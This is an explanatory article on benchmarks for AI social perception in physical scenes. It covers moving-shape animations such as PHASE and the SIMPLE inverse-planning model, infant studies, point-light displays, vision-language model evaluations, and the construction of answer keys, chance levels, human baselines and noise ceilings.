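# Benchmarks for whether AI models can perceive social interactions in physical scenes

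## What it means to see a social interaction, and how this is tested

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an answer key, so research groups can run different AI models on the same questions and compare the scores. In benchmarks of social perception, the items show two or more people, robots or animated shapes, and the questions are about who is interacting, what each party is trying to do, and whether they are helping, competing with or ignoring each other. The models tested are often vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text.

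Two people gripping the same box may be carrying it to a van together, or each may be trying to wrench it away from the other. A photograph could look the same either way, because the difference lies in which way each person pulls and where each wants the box to go. Even the motion can mislead. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, point out that two agents in a tug-of-war stay attached to the same object and move along with it, just as they would if they were carrying it together. The struggle shows only in the object's irregular movement, as first one side and then the other gains ground.

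A viewer of this scene can make four separate judgments. One is whether there is a social interaction at all. Nearness is not enough for that: at least one agent has to act on, with or in response to another, so two strangers who lean on the same crate without noticing each other are not interacting. Another judgment concerns the kind of interaction, such as carrying, tugging or handing over. Then there is each party's intention, the goal that party is pursuing, which no camera records and which a viewer has to infer from what the person visibly does. Finally there is the relation, meaning how the two parties' goals bear on each other: friendly, neutral or adversarial. (The word covers goals here and not feelings. Two good friends playing tug-of-war have an adversarial relation for as long as the game lasts.)

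Intentions and relations are easy to confuse. Suppose Anna wants the box in the van. If Ben wants it in the house, the two are competing. If Ben has no use for the box and only wants to stop Anna, he is obstructing her. The relation is adversarial in both cases, but Ben's intention is different, and so is what he will do if Anna gives up.

Tests often combine several of these judgments in one list of options. In *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes*, Yun and Lu (2025) had viewers choose among 27 labels for short animations. "Push" describes a movement, "bother" adds a purpose, and "ignore" almost means there is no interaction. When someone picks the wrong label, it is hard to tell which judgment was wrong.

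### Motives in moving shapes

People make these judgments from very little visual information. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduates a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked a first group of 34 viewers only to write down what happened, and 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. The remaining viewer answered almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The researchers told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". Half told the story as two men fighting over a woman.

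The analysis of why viewers saw what they saw matters more for test design than the stories do. A blow is easy to interpret. The large triangle rushes up to the small one and stops on contact, and at that moment the small one starts moving in the same direction. Everyone sees a hit, and the order of events determines who hit whom, so running the film backwards swaps attacker and victim. Prolonged contact is harder to interpret. When a triangle and the door move together, their movement alone doesn't show which is moving the other. Viewers saw the triangle as moving the door because elsewhere in the film triangles move by themselves and the door never does. Likewise, the moments of joint motion involving the box reveal little without the moments before and after them.

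It is also ambiguous what it means when one shape follows another. Heider and Simmel showed the whole film in reverse to a third group, of 44 viewers. In reverse, the small triangle and the disc are behind the large triangle in a scene where they circle the house. Four viewers described the small figures as chasing the large one, and five described the large one as leading them. Each viewer's description depended on the story they had already built. Heider and Simmel wrote, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves", and gave the example of the disc entering the house, which most viewers saw as hiding and a few saw as being pushed in.

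They wanted to know what in the film shaped people's responses and set aside whether those responses were correct, but a benchmark has to measure correctness.

Infant studies suggested that some of this perception starts early, although the best-known result is disputed. In the original 2007 experiment, described by Hamlin (2015) in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, a puppet tried and failed to climb a steep hill, one character bumped it up, and another bumped it down. Infants of six and ten months then tended to reach for the helper. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association* proposed that the infants were simply drawn to whichever character was associated with the climber's conspicuous bouncing. The bouncing would then be a shortcut cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer but is not what the experiment is meant to test. Hamlin replied with experiments that tested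 the bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber gazed toward its goal, and concluded that the gaze drove the preference.

A replication across many laboratories, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, found evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill set-up. It concluded that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, is absent, or develops later. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, acknowledge this and several other failures to replicate the effect, but cite pooled analyses that still show an overall preference for helpers. In their own online experiment with a different scenario, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away.

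Two recent studies test perception more directly. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) tested five-day-olds with plain grey balls on a slope. Eighteen newborns looked at a ball helping another uphill for 45.6 seconds on average, and at a ball pushing another down for 30.1 seconds. Eighteen others watched the pushing ball make identical movements against a ball that never moved by itself, and their looking times did not differ significantly. This control is the design's main strength because it keeps the push but removes the struggling climber. However, the samples are small, and the team's later replication covered only the social version.

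In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that infants of 14 and 15 months looked longer, a usual sign of surprise, when a character was helped by one that had earlier hindered it (20.9 seconds) than by one that had earlier helped it (17.2 seconds). The difference disappeared when the recipient was a new character. The infants seem to have remembered how two particular characters related to each other, and not simply that one of them was nice. The difference could also have disappeared because the new character confused them, a possibility that the researchers raise and that led them to run further experiments.

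### What a vision-language model receives

The people in these experiments watched continuous motion, but a vision-language model usually receives a series of still frames. Software takes frames from the video at intervals, sometimes includes the sound, and adds a text prompt with the question. Google's Gemini models receive one frame per second by default, though the rate may be lower for long videos. *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* reports benchmark tests in which nearly all the videos were sampled at one frame per second and then thinned to at most 256 frames, which leaves about one frame every seven seconds for a half-hour film.

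Stills taken a second apart can miss the motion that shows how two agents are interacting. If a box lurches to the left and comes back within that second, the stills show it in roughly the same place, or slightly nearer the van, as if two people were carrying it slowly. In the 1944 film, the collision looks like a blow because one triangle stops just as the other starts. Frames from either side of that instant show only that the triangles were close together and then were not. Frames can also miss the approach before contact, which can be very short. Ying and colleagues note that this approach often gives the intention away, whereas the agents' goals often become ambiguous once they are in sustained contact.

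Researchers can sample frames more densely, within limits. The animations that Yun and Lu used last two to six seconds at 50 frames per second, but OpenAI's GPT-4o could process at most 50 images at once, so they tried using every fifth frame and every fifteenth. Several newer Gemini models have what Google calls agentic video understanding, in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load and adjusts the frame rate to suit the question. This should help when the decisive moment is brief, if the model loads the right part.

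Motion information can also be lost after a model receives the frames. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) extracted the positions of people's joints from three-second clips and averaged them over all 90 frames. They note that this simplification probably discards information such as synchrony between two people. After averaging, two people carrying a box may look much like two people fighting over it.

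A score therefore depends on both the model and how the video is fed to it. If a paper leaves out the frame rate, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects poor social perception or missing frames.

### The parts of a benchmark

To turn the box example into a test item, a designer needs a stimulus (here, the clip), a question, and a reference answer, which is the answer that will count as right. The wording of the question determines which of the four judgments is tested. For example, "What are they doing?" calls for a kind of interaction, while "What does the person on the left want?" calls for an intention.

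Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but a model that would never have thought of "competing" may pick it if it is listed. Free-text answers avoid this, but a person or a second model has to decide whether "they both want it" counts as "competing". Some formats let the model express uncertainty. Ying and colleagues ask for a probability for each of three relations, and for each agent's ten most likely goals from a list of 36.

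With multiple choice, the score is usually the share of items on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. With ratings, it is more often the correlation between the model's ratings and people's. Either score is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the score that random guessing would get. With 27 labels to choose from, chance is one in 27, or just under 4 per cent. With three relations it is one in three, but a model can beat that without watching the films if one relation is more common than the others. In PHASE, the set of simulated animations that Ying and colleagues built, 200 of the 500 films show a friendly relation, so answering "friendly" every time would score 40 per cent over the whole set.

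The other standard of comparison is the human baseline, the score people get on the same items under stated conditions. This score depends heavily on the viewing conditions and also on how answers are counted. Viewers in Yun and Lu's labelling study could replay each animation as often as they liked, which is very different from seeing a few stills once. In the main experiment with PHASE, individual viewers named an agent's goal correctly 78 per cent of the time on average. In a separate experiment, the researchers took the most common answer for each film, and on the PHASE films that answer was right for 97 per cent of goals. Both figures are legitimate baselines, and a model can score above the average viewer but below the group's most common answer.

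### Where the reference answer comes from

Designers have three ways to fix the reference answer: a simulator, a recorded fact, or human judgment.

In a simulator, the designer gives each agent a goal, a planning program picks actions that serve it, and a physics engine works out how everything moves. Because the goal produced the motion, the answer key is right about the goal, barring bugs. But the goal may not be visible. If one shape blocks another halfway across the screen, the blocked one might have been heading for either of two corners, even though the key lists only one. Success on simulated shapes also may not carry over to people. Ying and colleagues list this among their limitations, because flat shapes have no gaze, jointed bodies or fine control of movement.

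A recorded fact is a note about a real performance, such as the instruction an actor received or where the box ended up. The animations in Yun and Lu's study came from a game of charades in which people moved two triangles on a touchscreen to act out a given word. The record reliably shows what the performer was asked to convey, but not whether viewers understood it. Yun and Lu showed 114 students the best animation they could find for each of the 27 words, and most of the animations received a range of labels. Some of this variation must come from words on the list having similar meanings, since a viewer who answers "huddle" for "hug" has hardly misread the scene. Still, a model that fails to recover the original word from one of these animations may be doing no worse than most people.

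For the 250 silent clips that Qin and Isik used, at least ten people rated each clip from 1 to 5 on separate scales, including how far apart the two people are, whether they face each other, whether they are communicating, and whether they are acting together physically. The average rating serves as the reference answer, which is a natural choice when the aim is to match human perception. Researchers can check the ratings by splitting the raters into two halves and measuring how well the halves agree. That agreement also limits how closely any model could match the ratings, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. Ratings cannot establish what the two people were actually doing. If two people are struggling over a box, ten raters who watch three silent seconds may all see them carrying it, and a model that correctly detects the struggle will lose marks. Averages can also hide disagreement.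 If five raters give a clip 1 and five give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had been unsure and chosen 3.

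## Tests with moving shapes whose goals are known

*PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) presents 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film, along with a first round of model tests. A simulator made each animation from goals that the designers had chosen beforehand, and the reference answers come from that simulator. All five PHASE researchers also took part in the larger 2026 study by Ying and colleagues.

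### From goals to films

Each film shows a flat arena from above and lasts 10 to 25 seconds. The two agents are trapezoids, and they can push or grab circles, of which there are at most two. Each corner has a coloured square called a landmark, and nothing can pass through the walls. For each film, the researchers choose one of 90 wall layouts, each agent's size and strength, and a starting position for everything that moves. Strength is the largest force an agent can exert, so a weak agent may struggle to move a circle that a strong one moves easily.

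Then they set the goals. An agent may have a goal of its own, such as getting the pink circle to the red landmark, or its goal may be to help or hinder the other agent. A number called α controls which of these applies. The agent's reward at each moment is

(1 − |α|) × (reward for its own goal) + α × (reward for the other agent's goal) − (cost of its action).

An agent with an α of 0 considers only its own goal. With α at 1, it ignores its own goal and gains whenever the other agent gains. With α at −1, it loses whenever the other gains. In the earlier example of Anna and the box, Ben has an α of 0 if he wants the box in the house, which happens to conflict with Anna's goal, and an α of −1 if he only wants to stop her. PHASE uses no values in between, so none of its agents helps another while also pursuing its own goal.

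Each agent has a sense of touch and a cone-shaped field of view, which walls and other bodies can block. It has the floor plan but must search for any circle outside its view. The designers give each agent the other's goal, so a helper never has to work out what to help with. At each step, four times per second of film, a planning program picks a subgoal for each agent, such as touching the circle, and then an action that serves it: a push in one of eight directions, a turn, a grab, a release or a stop. A physics engine then applies both agents' forces and works out where everything ends up. A tug-of-war can therefore develop without anyone drawing it, when two agents grab the same circle and head for different corners.

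Netanyahu and colleagues counted 14 physical goals, plus helping and hindering. Ying and colleagues replace helping and hindering with the specific outcomes an agent wants, such as "Get green agent away from blue lm" (where "lm" is a landmark). This gives 36 goals, so a random guess is right less than 3 per cent of the time. They sort the pairs of goals into four scenario types, and the type determines the relation between the agents.

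| Scenario type | The two agents' goals | Example | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | A shared goal | One agent brings a circle past a barrier to a partner too large to get through, and they carry it on together | Friendly |
| Independent | Different goals that do not conflict | Each agent heads for its own landmark | Neutral |
| Competing | Conflicting goals for the same object | Each agent pulls the only circle towards a different landmark | Adversarial |
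| Opposing | One agent aims to stop the other from reaching its goal | One agent chases and the other tries to get away | Adversarial |

The answer key for a film comes directly from these settings, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Only the rule for deriving the shapes' relation from their goals is a convention. For instance, PHASE counts a chase as adversarial, although some viewers might call it a game of tag.

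An answer key of this kind is only useful if people can see the goals in the motion. To check this, the researchers had 130 people label the 100 test films with any of 23 terms, from "stalking" and "stealing" to "helping" and "not interacting". Eighteen of the terms were each chosen by at least half the viewers of at least one film, so the films cover a fair range of recognisable behaviour.

The researchers also tested whether the agents move as people would. Three people steered the trapezoids from separate screens, in scenes that matched the 100 test films, with both players' goals announced in advance. Another 186 people then watched either the human-steered films or the simulated ones and rated from 1 to 5 how likely humans would be to behave this way. The human-steered films averaged 4.06 and the simulated ones 3.98.

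Viewers rated the simulated behaviour about as believable as the human players'. Ying and colleagues call the two kinds of film indistinguishable, but the test does not establish this, because no viewer saw both kinds and tried to tell them apart, and three players tapping keys are a small sample of human movement. The simulated films may also be a little easier to interpret, since the viewers' most common answer about the relation was right for 99 per cent of them, compared with 92 per cent of the human-steered films.

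### Explaining a film by simulating it

The researchers built a model for these films called SIMPLE (for simulation, planning and local estimation). It uses inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goals by finding those that would have led to its actions. SIMPLE also accounts for physics, while earlier models of this kind mostly treated actions as moves on a board.

A hypothesis in SIMPLE specifies a goal, a value of α, and a strength for each of the two agents. It has to include strength because the same motion can suggest different goals depending on how strong the agent is. For example, a trapezoid that leans on a circle without moving it may be trying to push the circle but be too weak, or it may be guarding the circle.

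SIMPLE takes a hypothesis, feeds it to the planner and the physics engine, and gets a simulated film. It then measures, at every step, how far the simulated positions lie from the observed ones, and adds up these distances into a total error E. The likelihood of the observed film under hypothesis h is

P(film | h) = exp(−β × E),

where β is a positive constant that sets how harshly the model punishes errors. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the film: it is proportional to this likelihood times the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the film.

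In a tug-of-war example with only two hypotheses, "competing" means the red agent wants the circle on the yellow landmark and the green agent wants it on the blue one, while "collaborating" means both want it on the yellow one. In the observed film, the circle jerks back and forth. In the collaborating simulation it moves steadily towards yellow, so the total error is 3. In the competing simulation it also jerks, but at slightly different moments, so the error is 1. With β = 1 and equal priors, the likelihoods are exp(−1) = 0.368 for competing and exp(−3) = 0.050 for collaborating. The posterior for competing is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.050), or about 0.88.

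Only β times the difference in error matters here. Ying and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the competing hypothesis would need an error 40 units lower to reach the same 0.88. A 25-second film has about 100 steps, so an error that averages 0.4 units lower per step is enough.

Testing every hypothesis is impractical because each needs its own simulation, and two agents with 36 possible goals each make 1,296 pairs of goals, even before counting different strengths. SIMPLE therefore starts with 15 guesses based on simple cues. If an agent ended up at a landmark or moved closer to it, the agent probably wanted to be there. SIMPLE simulates each guess and looks for a ten-step stretch where the simulation and the film disagree, favouring the stretches with the largest errors. It draws a new guess from that stretch alone, then uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to choose between the old guess and the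 new one. This rule favours the hypothesis that explains the film better but sometimes accepts a worse one, so that the search doesn't get stuck. After six rounds, SIMPLE calculates the probability of each goal by adding up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that share it.

In theory, a sampler of this kind converges to the true posterior if it runs long enough. Six rounds with 15 guesses can only approximate it, but in the 2021 tests they raised the share of goals SIMPLE identified correctly from 79.5 per cent, with its initial guesses alone, to 87 per cent. The share was 83.5 per cent when SIMPLE drew its new guesses from the whole film instead of from the stretch where it had gone wrong.

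The simulator can also predict movement beyond the observed footage. Netanyahu and colleagues gave the models the first five seconds of a film and had them predict where everything would move in the next five. SIMPLE's average position error was 3.84 units, compared with 7.02 and 7.08 for two neural networks designed to predict pedestrians' paths.

This takes a lot of computing. Judging one film requires 105 simulated films, 15 for the starting guesses and 15 for each of six rounds of updates, and the planner looks ahead a thousand times for every action in each simulation. Ying and colleagues doubt that people do this much computation when they see at a glance that two others are fighting.

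### How people and models scored

In the 2026 study, 200 people each judged ten of the test films, so every film had 20 judges. On average, they named the relation correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for goals. They also agreed closely. The answers from two random halves of the judges correlated at 0.96 for relations and 0.92 for goals.

The most common answers, which the 2021 paper uses as its human baseline, are more accurate than the average viewer's (97 per cent for goals and 99 per cent for relations). This is because viewers' mistakes tend to be outvoted when they differ. If three viewers each have an independent 78 per cent chance of being right, at least two of them will be right about 88 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises further with more viewers, and also with a longer list of options, because the wrong answers are spread across it. If eight of 20 viewers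 pick the right goal and the other 12 spread their answers over six wrong ones, the right goal is probably still the most common answer. The group loses this advantage when a film misleads everyone in the same way.

How SIMPLE compares with people depends on the baseline. In 2021 it scored 87 per cent on goals, ten points below the human figure. In 2026, measured against the average individual, it did not differ significantly from people in three of the four scenario types for goals and in all four for relations. With so few films per type, this is weak evidence that SIMPLE matches people, but it was clearly the best of the models that Ying and colleagues compared. Its probabilities correlated with the spread of human answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while every other model was below 0.6. It still agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other, and the gap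 was wider for relations.

The other models were SocialGNN, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a version of SIMPLE without the physics. SocialGNN is a neural network that Malik and Isik designed to judge relations. It represents the agents and objects in each frame as points, with a link between any two that touch. Ying and colleagues added points for the landmarks and trained the network to name goals as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, received the film, a written explanation of the arena, and the full list of goals.

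Competing scenes were the hardest. SocialGNN misjudged the relation in all of them, mostly because it mistook competing agents for collaborators. The mistake is understandable because the network relies on contact, and the links between the agents and the circle are the same in a tug-of-war as in joint carrying. Ying and colleagues also describe Gemini's accuracy in competing scenes as low, but they give no number in the text.

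SIMPLE also made errors here, but of a different kind. It identified the relation correctly in 91 per cent of the competing films but the goals in only 59 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for people. In one film, the green agent steals the blue circle from the red agent to take it somewhere else. SIMPLE identified the red agent's goal correctly but gave most weight to the explanation that the green agent only wanted to keep the circle away from red's landmark. The two explanations predict almost the same motion, and both make the relation adversarial, so SIMPLE got the goal wrong but the relation right.

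These percentages are consistent with a set of only eleven competing films (10 of 11 relations, 13 of 22 goals). SocialGNN's score of zero is still striking, but a difference of ten or fifteen points means little with so few films.

Ying and colleagues also describe SocialGNN's training inconsistently. They divide PHASE into 320 films for training, 80 for validation and 100 for testing, but also write that they trained the network on "the 500 training videos". If these are the whole of PHASE, SocialGNN trained on the test films and their answers, so its scores are too high and SIMPLE's lead over it is larger than it appears. But SocialGNN got every one of the competing test films wrong, which is unlikely if it had trained on them, so 500 is more likely a slip for 320, or refers to a separate batch of films.

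### Do the failures show a lack of physical reasoning?

Ying and colleagues call SocialGNN and Gemini feedforward models, which map visual patterns straight to an answer without simulating what might have produced them. Based on these results, they argue that such models lack the physical reasoning that social perception needs, and that people do something closer to what SIMPLE does.

The best evidence that inverse planning alone can't explain SIMPLE's success comes from a version of the model without physics. This version also reasons backwards from behaviour to goals, but it only receives a list of facts at each moment, such as "the red agent is touching the circle" or "the circle is on the landmark". It could recognise a neutral relation when two agents acted independently, but it named only 35 per cent of the goals correctly in those same films. Because this version lacks the exact paths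 as well as the forces, the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss in accuracy is due to physics and how much to coarser information.

The comparison with Gemini is much less informative because SIMPLE doesn't process video. It receives the exact position of every shape and interprets these positions with the same kind of planner and physics engine that generated the films. Gemini had to find the shapes in the images and make sense of an unfamiliar world from a page of instructions. Ying and colleagues write that SIMPLE needs no training, which is nearly true, although a small network that estimates the agents' strengths was trained on PHASE films. SIMPLE needs little training because the rules of the arena are built into it.

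Gemini may also have missed the decisive motion. Ying and colleagues do not give the frame rate, but at Google's default of one frame per second, the model would see only 10 to 25 stills from a PHASE film. "Feedforward" is an odd description of Gemini, because Ying and colleagues left its thinking budget at the default setting. It could therefore generate intermediate reasoning before it answered and, in principle, compare explanations in words.

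SocialGNN is a fairer comparison for SIMPLE in this respect because it also gets its data from the simulator, so its failure on competing scenes can't be due to errors in detecting the shapes. But 80 per cent of the test films use wall layouts that are absent from SocialGNN's training films, whereas SIMPLE's simulator starts with the layout of the film being tested.

Garcia and Isik (2025) showed in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* that a feedforward model can do much better on relations, even from raw pixels. They started with V-JEPA 2.1, a video model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, and adjusted it using people's judgments about which of three short clips of real people was the odd one out. They then froze the model, trained a simple classifier on its output for 400 PHASE films, and tested the classifier on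 the remaining 100. It identified the relation correctly 81 per cent of the time, up from 55 per cent before the adjustment and close to the rate at which people agreed with one another, about 83 per cent.

Garcia and Isik call this zero-shot transfer, but the term fits only the video model, because the classifier learned from 400 labelled PHASE films. They tested only relations, and a model can do fairly well on those and badly on goals. In 2021, a neural network given the simulator's data scored 77 per cent on relations and 40.5 per cent on goals. The test set also has so few competing scenes that a model could get all of them wrong and still reach 81 per cent. The result refutes the idea that pattern-based models can't distinguish friends from enemies in these films, but not the narrower claim that they struggle to infer each agent's goal.

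Schulze Buschoff, Akata and Bethge (2025, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) tested vision-language models more broadly, with controlled experiments on intuitive physics, causal reasoning and intuitive psychology, the everyday reasoning people use to work out what others want. The models interpreted visual data well but did worse than people in all three areas. This could be because social perception depends on physical reasoning, or because the models miss details in the images that both physical and social tasks require.

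Ying and colleagues plan to train a feedforward network to reproduce SIMPLE's answers without running simulations. If that works, it would show that such networks can do as SIMPLE does without a simulator, and the remaining question would be what they need to be trained on.

### Animations made by hand

The goals in PHASE can be written as places on a map. People who watch moving shapes also see behavior such as flirting, bothering and mocking. Yun and Lu studied how people organise these impressions, using the 27 charades animations described earlier. Seventy students viewed the animations three at a time and picked the odd one out. Their choices revealed two broad groups, one in which the triangles come close to each other, as in "hug" and "approach", and one in which at least one triangle moves away, as in "throw" and "ignore".

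Yun and Lu then tried to predict these judgments. Simple measures of motion, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between the triangles, correlated with them at 0.34. The verbs in other people's descriptions of the films correlated at 0.41, and the original charades words at only 0.14. Motion and verbs explained different parts of the judgments, so people seem to rely on both how the shapes move and what they take the shapes to be doing. But the noise ceiling was 0.81, so neither measure captures a large part of human perception.

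Given frames from the same animations, OpenAI's GPT-4o spread its answers over fewer labels than people did. It chose "follow", "avoid" and "hug" most often. People also favoured "follow" and "avoid", but chose "bother", "encircle" and "kiss" well above chance too. Unlike a plain description of movement, "bother" suggests why a triangle keeps approaching.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, twelve animations that psychologists have long used to study how people attribute mental states. In four of the clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or tricks another. In another four, one chases or follows another, and in the last four, the triangles drift at random. The models described each clip in their own words, and three language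 models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles.

For the clips about persuasion and trickery, the nine models averaged 2.3 for attributing intention, and all of them scored below the average of 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. The models' average was only slightly higher than their 2.0 for the clips of plain chasing and following. On a second scale, which runs from 0 to 3 and measures how well the description fits the clip, the models scored 0.9 and the adults 1.7.

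This is better evidence about current models than a single run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the models saw still frames instead of video. Zhang and colleagues gave them each clip of about 20 seconds as one picture, a grid of 16 frames taken more than a second apart. The models had trouble using the order of the frames in this form. When the frames were not numbered, none of the nine models attributed the most intention to the mental-state clips, less to the chases and the least to the random drifting, but five did when the frames were numbered. Reversing the order of the frames for four of the models barely changed the average scores. Reversing Heider and Simmel's film changed what people thought was happening, so a model that follows the action should respond differently too.

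The scoring adds some uncertainty because human raters scored the adults in the earlier study, while language models scored the models here. Zhang and colleagues tested their judges on 14 sample descriptions with known scores and found them accurate to within half a point, but did not check the judges' scores of the models' actual answers against human ratings. An error of that size would not close a two-point gap, but it could easily produce the small difference between the mental-state clips and the chases.

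### People reduced to dots

Point-light displays can show body movements that triangles can't, such as reaching out an arm or turning one's back, while still hiding faces, clothes and surroundings. They show only dots at a person's main joints, which move as the person did during a motion-capture recording. People easily recognise actions in them. These displays have a clear advantage over ordinary video for testing social perception, because a model can't see the setting, such as a boxing ring, and infer a fight from it.

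Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a benchmark that includes 70 point-light displays of social interactions, from shaking hands to quarrelling. Six vision-language models had to pick the right action or intention from three options. They also described what they saw, and another model marked the descriptions. Averaged over these tasks, the models scored between about 28 and 50 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring highest. Two people scored above 93 per cent.

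Kadambi and colleagues report that all the models beat chance on the multiple-choice questions, but several of the scores they list are below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. With 70 items, a model that guesses every time will usually score between 22 and 44 per cent. Only one score, Gemini's 48 per cent on intentions, is clearly above that range.

However, the models saw only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each recording, at a width of 128 pixels. At 30 frames per second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement, too short to show most handshakes or a quarrel. Some of the results for single actions are consistent with this limit. The models answered correctly 75 per cent of the time for holding hands, which a single still can show, and 8 per cent of the time for violence. Each figure comes from a handful of answers, so the contrast is only suggestive.

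## Comparing models with people's ratings of short films

Films of real people show the faces, clothes and surroundings that animations of triangles and dots leave out. No simulator sets the goals of the people in these films, so researchers usually use viewers' average ratings as the reference answers.

Two studies comparing models with people's ratings appear to reach opposite conclusions. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models with people and found that models working from images or video predict social judgments poorly. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that an OpenAI model's ratings of film scenes matched the average of people's ratings better than a typical individual's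 ratings did.

### From a model's features to a rating

Garcia and colleagues used the 250 silent three-second clips described earlier and people's average ratings of them on eight scales. The scales cover distance, facing, communicating, acting jointly, the size of the scene, whether the action involves an object, how pleasant the scene is (valence) and how intense it is (arousal).

Most of the models could not have answered a question about any of this. The set included 348 image models, many of them trained to sort photographs into categories, and eight video models. These are vision models, which take in pictures and produce numbers but no text. Each layer of such a model turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features. Garcia and colleagues compressed each list to about 4,700 features and looked for a formula that converts them into a rating:

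predicted rating = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here the f's are the features and the w's are weights, which the researchers fitted on 200 of the clips. With thousands of features and only 200 clips, countless sets of weights would reproduce the 200 ratings exactly, and most of them would be useless on a new clip. Ridge regression avoids this by choosing the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + α × (sum of squared weights),

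where α sets how strongly the method favours small weights. The researchers used the same 200 clips to pick the best layer of each model for each scale. They then predicted the ratings of the other 50 clips. A model's score is the correlation between these predictions and people's average ratings, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Predictions that are always one point too low lose nothing.

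This method helps the models by giving each of them 200 examples of people's ratings. But it finds only information that a weighted sum can extract, so a model that contains the relevant information in a more complex form could still get a low score.

The researchers gave the image models seven frames from each clip and averaged the features across frames. In early tests, using a single frame gave almost identical results, so these scores mostly reflect what a still picture shows.

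### How high a score could be

Disagreement among raters sets the noise ceiling. Suppose ten people rate five clips for how much the two people in them are communicating, and a researcher splits the raters into two groups of five. One group's averages are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other's are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The groups broadly agree but order two pairs of clips differently, so their averages correlate at 0.8. If a new group of people would only reach 0.8, it makes little sense to expect a model to reach 1. A model that scores 0.6 has reached 75 per cent of this ceiling.

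However, a model's correlation with the average of all ten people's ratings can exceed 0.8. Each group's average combines a shared judgment with the quirks of five people, and averaging all ten reduces that noise. The Spearman–Brown correction gives an estimated correlation of (2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89 between two groups of ten. A model that predicted the shared judgment exactly would add no noise, so it would correlate with the average of all ten at √0.89, or about 0.94. The same model can therefore reach a different percentage of the ceiling in different papers, depending on which of these figures the researchers use as the ceiling.

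The ceiling helps distinguish a weak model from noisy ratings. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested how well vision-language models predict the emotions that pictures evoke in viewers. People agreed less about arousal than about anything else, with a correlation of only 0.69 between two halves of the raters in one set of pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached at least 98 per cent of the ceiling for valence, but only 56 to 68 per cent for arousal. If disagreement among raters were the only problem, the model should have come close to the ceiling for arousal too.

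### What the captions contributed

Garcia and colleagues also tested language models, which predicted the social ratings best. For the size of the scene, distance and facing, no type of model was clearly ahead on average. The best single model was an image model for those three scales and a language model for all the others. The table shows the language model and the image model with the highest average over the eight scales.

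| Scale | Best language model overall | Best image model overall |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Action involves an object | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Communicating | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Acting jointly | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Valence | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.68 | 0.39 |

With 50 test clips, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.39 to 0.75, so small differences in this table mean little. The gaps for acting jointly and arousal are more trustworthy because they also appear in the averages over all the models, where language models scored significantly higher than both image and video models. Video models did better than image models on communicating, valence and arousal. An image model's size and training made little difference.

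But the language models received captions instead of the clips. The captions came from 150 people who watched the clips and described each in a sentence, and the models received at least five captions per clip. The caption writers had therefore already found the two figures, worked out what they were doing and put it into words. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to these writers, which asked for the "actions and interactions" in the clip, may have helped the models. It is easy to predict a high rating for communicating from a caption that describes two people talking. The result shows that a short human description contains much of what raters respond to, but it doesn't test whether a language model could have produced that description.

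The models' scores mostly didn't depend on the grammar of the captions. When the researchers shuffled the words, the scores dropped only for acting jointly and the size of the scene. "The man pushes the woman" and "the woman pushes the man" contain the same words, so shuffling them removes the information about who pushed whom. A model could still do well on most of these scales because none of them measures who did what to whom.

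Garcia and colleagues also used the models to predict the brain activity of four people who watched the clips in a scanner. The language models no longer did best, and video models were the most accurate on average in several regions that respond to motion, bodies and social interaction. This is some evidence against the idea that people judge such clips by first putting them into words.

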